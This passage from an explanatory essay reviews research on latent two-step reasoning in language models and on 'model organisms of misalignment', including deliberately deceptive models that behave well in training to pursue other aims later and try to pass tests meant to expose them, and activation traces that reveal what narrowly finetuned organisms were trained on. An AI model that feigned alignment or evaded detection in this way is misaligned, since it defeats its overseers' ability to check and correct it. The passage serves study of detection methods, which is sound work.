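Here h is the activation at the end of the phrase and e is the original model's activation for the new entity. Balesni and his co-authors tried a different extra loss, which pushed the activation towards the word to output or its input embedding. Those versions did no better than ordinary training in Shi's tests either.

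The extra loss trains the first step on phrases much like the one in the question, which makes that step easier than it is for the model's own knowledge. Scores higher than those in the first column therefore do not mean that the model has become better at reasoning in general. The method also needs an existing representation of the bridge, which a model does not have for an invented person. It can therefore explain why a new fact about a familiar entity is hard to use, but the cause of the failure with two invented facts is less certain.

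### Real facts in unlikely combinations

Researchers can also make memorisation unlikely without training the model, by combining real facts that nobody would normally put together. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The questions have enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

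GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Adding 300 counting tokens after the question had raised Gemini's score from 46%, and it nearly doubled the score on three-step questions. Users cannot turn off Gemini's reasoning, so the test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning was hidden.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer stranger questions. Subramani made up a new one, asking for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Because the question was new, a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

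These results show that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, and that this ability has improved greatly since the models Balesni and his co-authors trained, though it remains limited. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off combined two remembered facts 37% to 64% of the time, but completed chains of four or more at most 12% of the time, although they knew every fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the same models got at least 94% right for chains of up to three. The difficulty therefore lies in recalling facts from the weights and using them in sequence, not in the invented names themselves.

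Evidence from inside a model also suggests two-step reasoning. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes puzzles in which Gemma-2-27B has to infer an unstated two-step relation from example pairs. It reports signs that the model represents the bridge between the two steps before it computes the answer.

Tests on small models may be misleadingly negative. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models trained from scratch on ordinary text with a question about birth years. The prompt contains all the facts in a few short sentences, and guessing is right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, got only about half right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Smaller models showed no sign of the ability.

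### The case for model organisms

Despite these problems, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) argues for building artificial examples, because some failures are hard to study in any other way. The paper is concerned with models that behave well in training in order to pursue a different aim later. Such a model would try to pass the tests meant to expose it, so researchers need some models they know are deceptive because they made them that way. They can then check which methods detect the deception and which remove it.

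Researchers can also train a model organism repeatedly under different conditions to find out what causes a behaviour, which they can't do with a commercial model. Li and colleagues had to train one model many times to discover that copies of it could track shuffled objects by different methods.

Hubinger and his co-authors recognise that explicitly training a model to produce a behaviour shows only that the model is capable of it. They describe a scale of realism that runs from such demonstrations, through behaviour that appears in specially favourable conditions, to behaviour that appears in normal training or even in training designed to prevent it. They propose starting with the demonstrations and gradually giving the model less help. The amount of help still required indicates how far the behaviour is from arising naturally.

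Most toy tasks are at the easy end of this scale. The star graph task shows that a network can look ahead when no other strategy works, but ordinary models often write a rhyme without planning it.

One commenter on the proposal objected that experiments with any such help reveal little about what a model would do without it. Another replied that the amount of training needed to produce a behaviour measures how strongly the model is biased against it. This measure is more useful for comparing behaviours than for predicting whether they will arise in practice. If one behaviour takes ten times as much training as another, it is probably less likely to arise without help, but we still don't know whether either will.

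Another objection is that an artificial model might produce the right behaviour by the wrong mechanism, so that a remedy that works on it would not work on a model that acquired the behaviour in ordinary training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a real risk. They suggest producing the same behaviour in many different ways and relying on conclusions that hold for all of them. To account for differences in size, they suggest repeating experiments on a series of larger models and following the trend. Neither precaution would necessarily have helped Balesni and colleagues, because their four models, which came from three developers, all failed in the same way as a result of the same kind of training.

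### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a more specific problem when they examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents. The rest gave harmful advice, had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, or played a game in which they hid a word.

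The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and compared their activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

trace = average activation of the trained model − average activation of the original

When the researchers translated this difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training topic. The difference should have revealed little if training had affected only the relevant topic. The researchers could also exaggerate the difference's effect by adding it back to the model's activations. When they did this to a model trained on false baking advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it responded with garbled text about cakes.

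They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also ask the models a limited number of questions. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

| What the agent had | Found the general aim (%) | Found most details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| 50 questions, no traces | 39 | 1 |

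This is a problem for anyone using model organisms to test interpretability tools. A tool might identify a deceptive model from the subject of its training documents, without detecting anything related to deception, and then fail on a model that became deceptive in some other way. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

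The researchers suspected overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they restored the original value of the part of the activations that carried the trace in three of the models. Loss on the training documents rose, so the trace had been useful there. On ordinary text, loss fell in two of the models, as expected if the trace was interfering with predictions there. In the third it rose slightly, but it also rose when they reset unrelated parts of the activations, so that result is hard to interpret.

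Minder and his co-authors tried to remedy this by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 pieces to 40,000 artificial documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general aim. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Adding too much web text may produce a more natural model that lacks the property it was meant to have. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing that property, though they cannot rule out other side effects of narrow training.

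Defenders of model organisms can reasonably blame this on how researchers have made them so far, since changing the data removes most of the trace. Adding ordinary text would also suit Balesni's experiment. It would not give the model a shortcut, because ordinary text does not mention that Hay was born in Showing. But it might not restore two-step reasoning if the model fails because it was never trained to use that fact as a second step.
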